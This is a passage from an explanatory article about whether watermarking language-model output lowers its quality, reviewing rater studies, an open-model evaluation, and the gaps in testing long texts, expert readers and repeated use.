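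Anthropic also overstates the Google result, saying that human raters comparing answers side by side "saw no difference in quality". Dathathri and colleagues reported no significant difference in the raters' preferences, which could also happen if raters saw many differences that balanced out. Both Google studies tested Google's models. They support the view that a well-built tournament watermark does little harm, but they can't show whether another company made a mistake in fitting the method to its own model.

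Outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison on Claude. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that no company has released the paired outputs a test would need, and that users can't switch the watermark off. Eligible independent researchers can use Anthropic's detector, which is in private preview, to check whether a text carries the watermark, but not to see what the same model would have written without it.

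*Watermarks Without Verification* therefore tested a related watermark on open models, with a language model as the judge. For each of 500 open-ended questions, a model wrote a marked answer, an unmarked answer from the same random seed and another unmarked answer from a different seed. The judge compared each pair in both orders and called most of them ties. The marked answers had overall win rates of 50.1% and 51.5%, well within the paper's equivalence range of 45% to 55%.

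The second unmarked answer provides the baseline that earlier comparisons of meaning lacked. Marked and unmarked answers were as similar as two unmarked answers were, to within half a percent. On 364 coding problems, a Gemma model passed the tests 61.8% of the time with the watermark and 61.4% without, and the interval for the difference ran from −1.4 to +2.1 points. These results match the predictions of the theory of distortion-free watermarks, but no person read the answers.

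### Readers and texts outside the tests

The side-by-side studies asked computer-science students, paid annotators and other raters to read explanations and replies to everyday instructions. None recruited professional writers or editors, who are most likely to care whether a sentence says "leaped" or "jumped". For a single answer from a distortion-free scheme that masks repeated phrases, readers' expertise shouldn't matter, because the watermark doesn't change the odds of each answer when averaged over keys. Professional readers would be more useful for testing a green-list watermark, which changes those odds. They could also look for quirks that a particular key produces.

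Length matters for a similar reason. The TextSeal answers averaged 150 tokens, and more than a third of the marked ones had too weak a signal for the detector to flag at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. Vicuna's prompt asked for 200 to 300 words. When a novelist drafts chapters in separate requests, the watermark uses the same key throughout, so the same four tokens tend to lead to the same next word wherever the alternatives are about equally likely. A reader would see nothing odd on one page but might notice over 300 pages that characters keep reacting in the same way. None of the paired studies gave anyone a text that long.

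Someone who uses the same assistant often could come to notice the watermark's pattern across many short texts. A person who asks for ten emails a day reads thousands of passages watermarked with one key over a year. The Gemini trial probably included frequent users, but it compared pooled ratings of separate answers, so it couldn't show whether they tired of the watermarked version over time.

Retries are the simplest of these cases to test. Researchers could show people five answers to the same prompt, either all marked or all unmarked, and ask them to choose the best one or say how varied the set is. In the studies covered here, readers either compared one marked answer with one answer from another source or rated a single answer, so the results can't be used to tell whether the fifth attempt at a sentence differed from the first.
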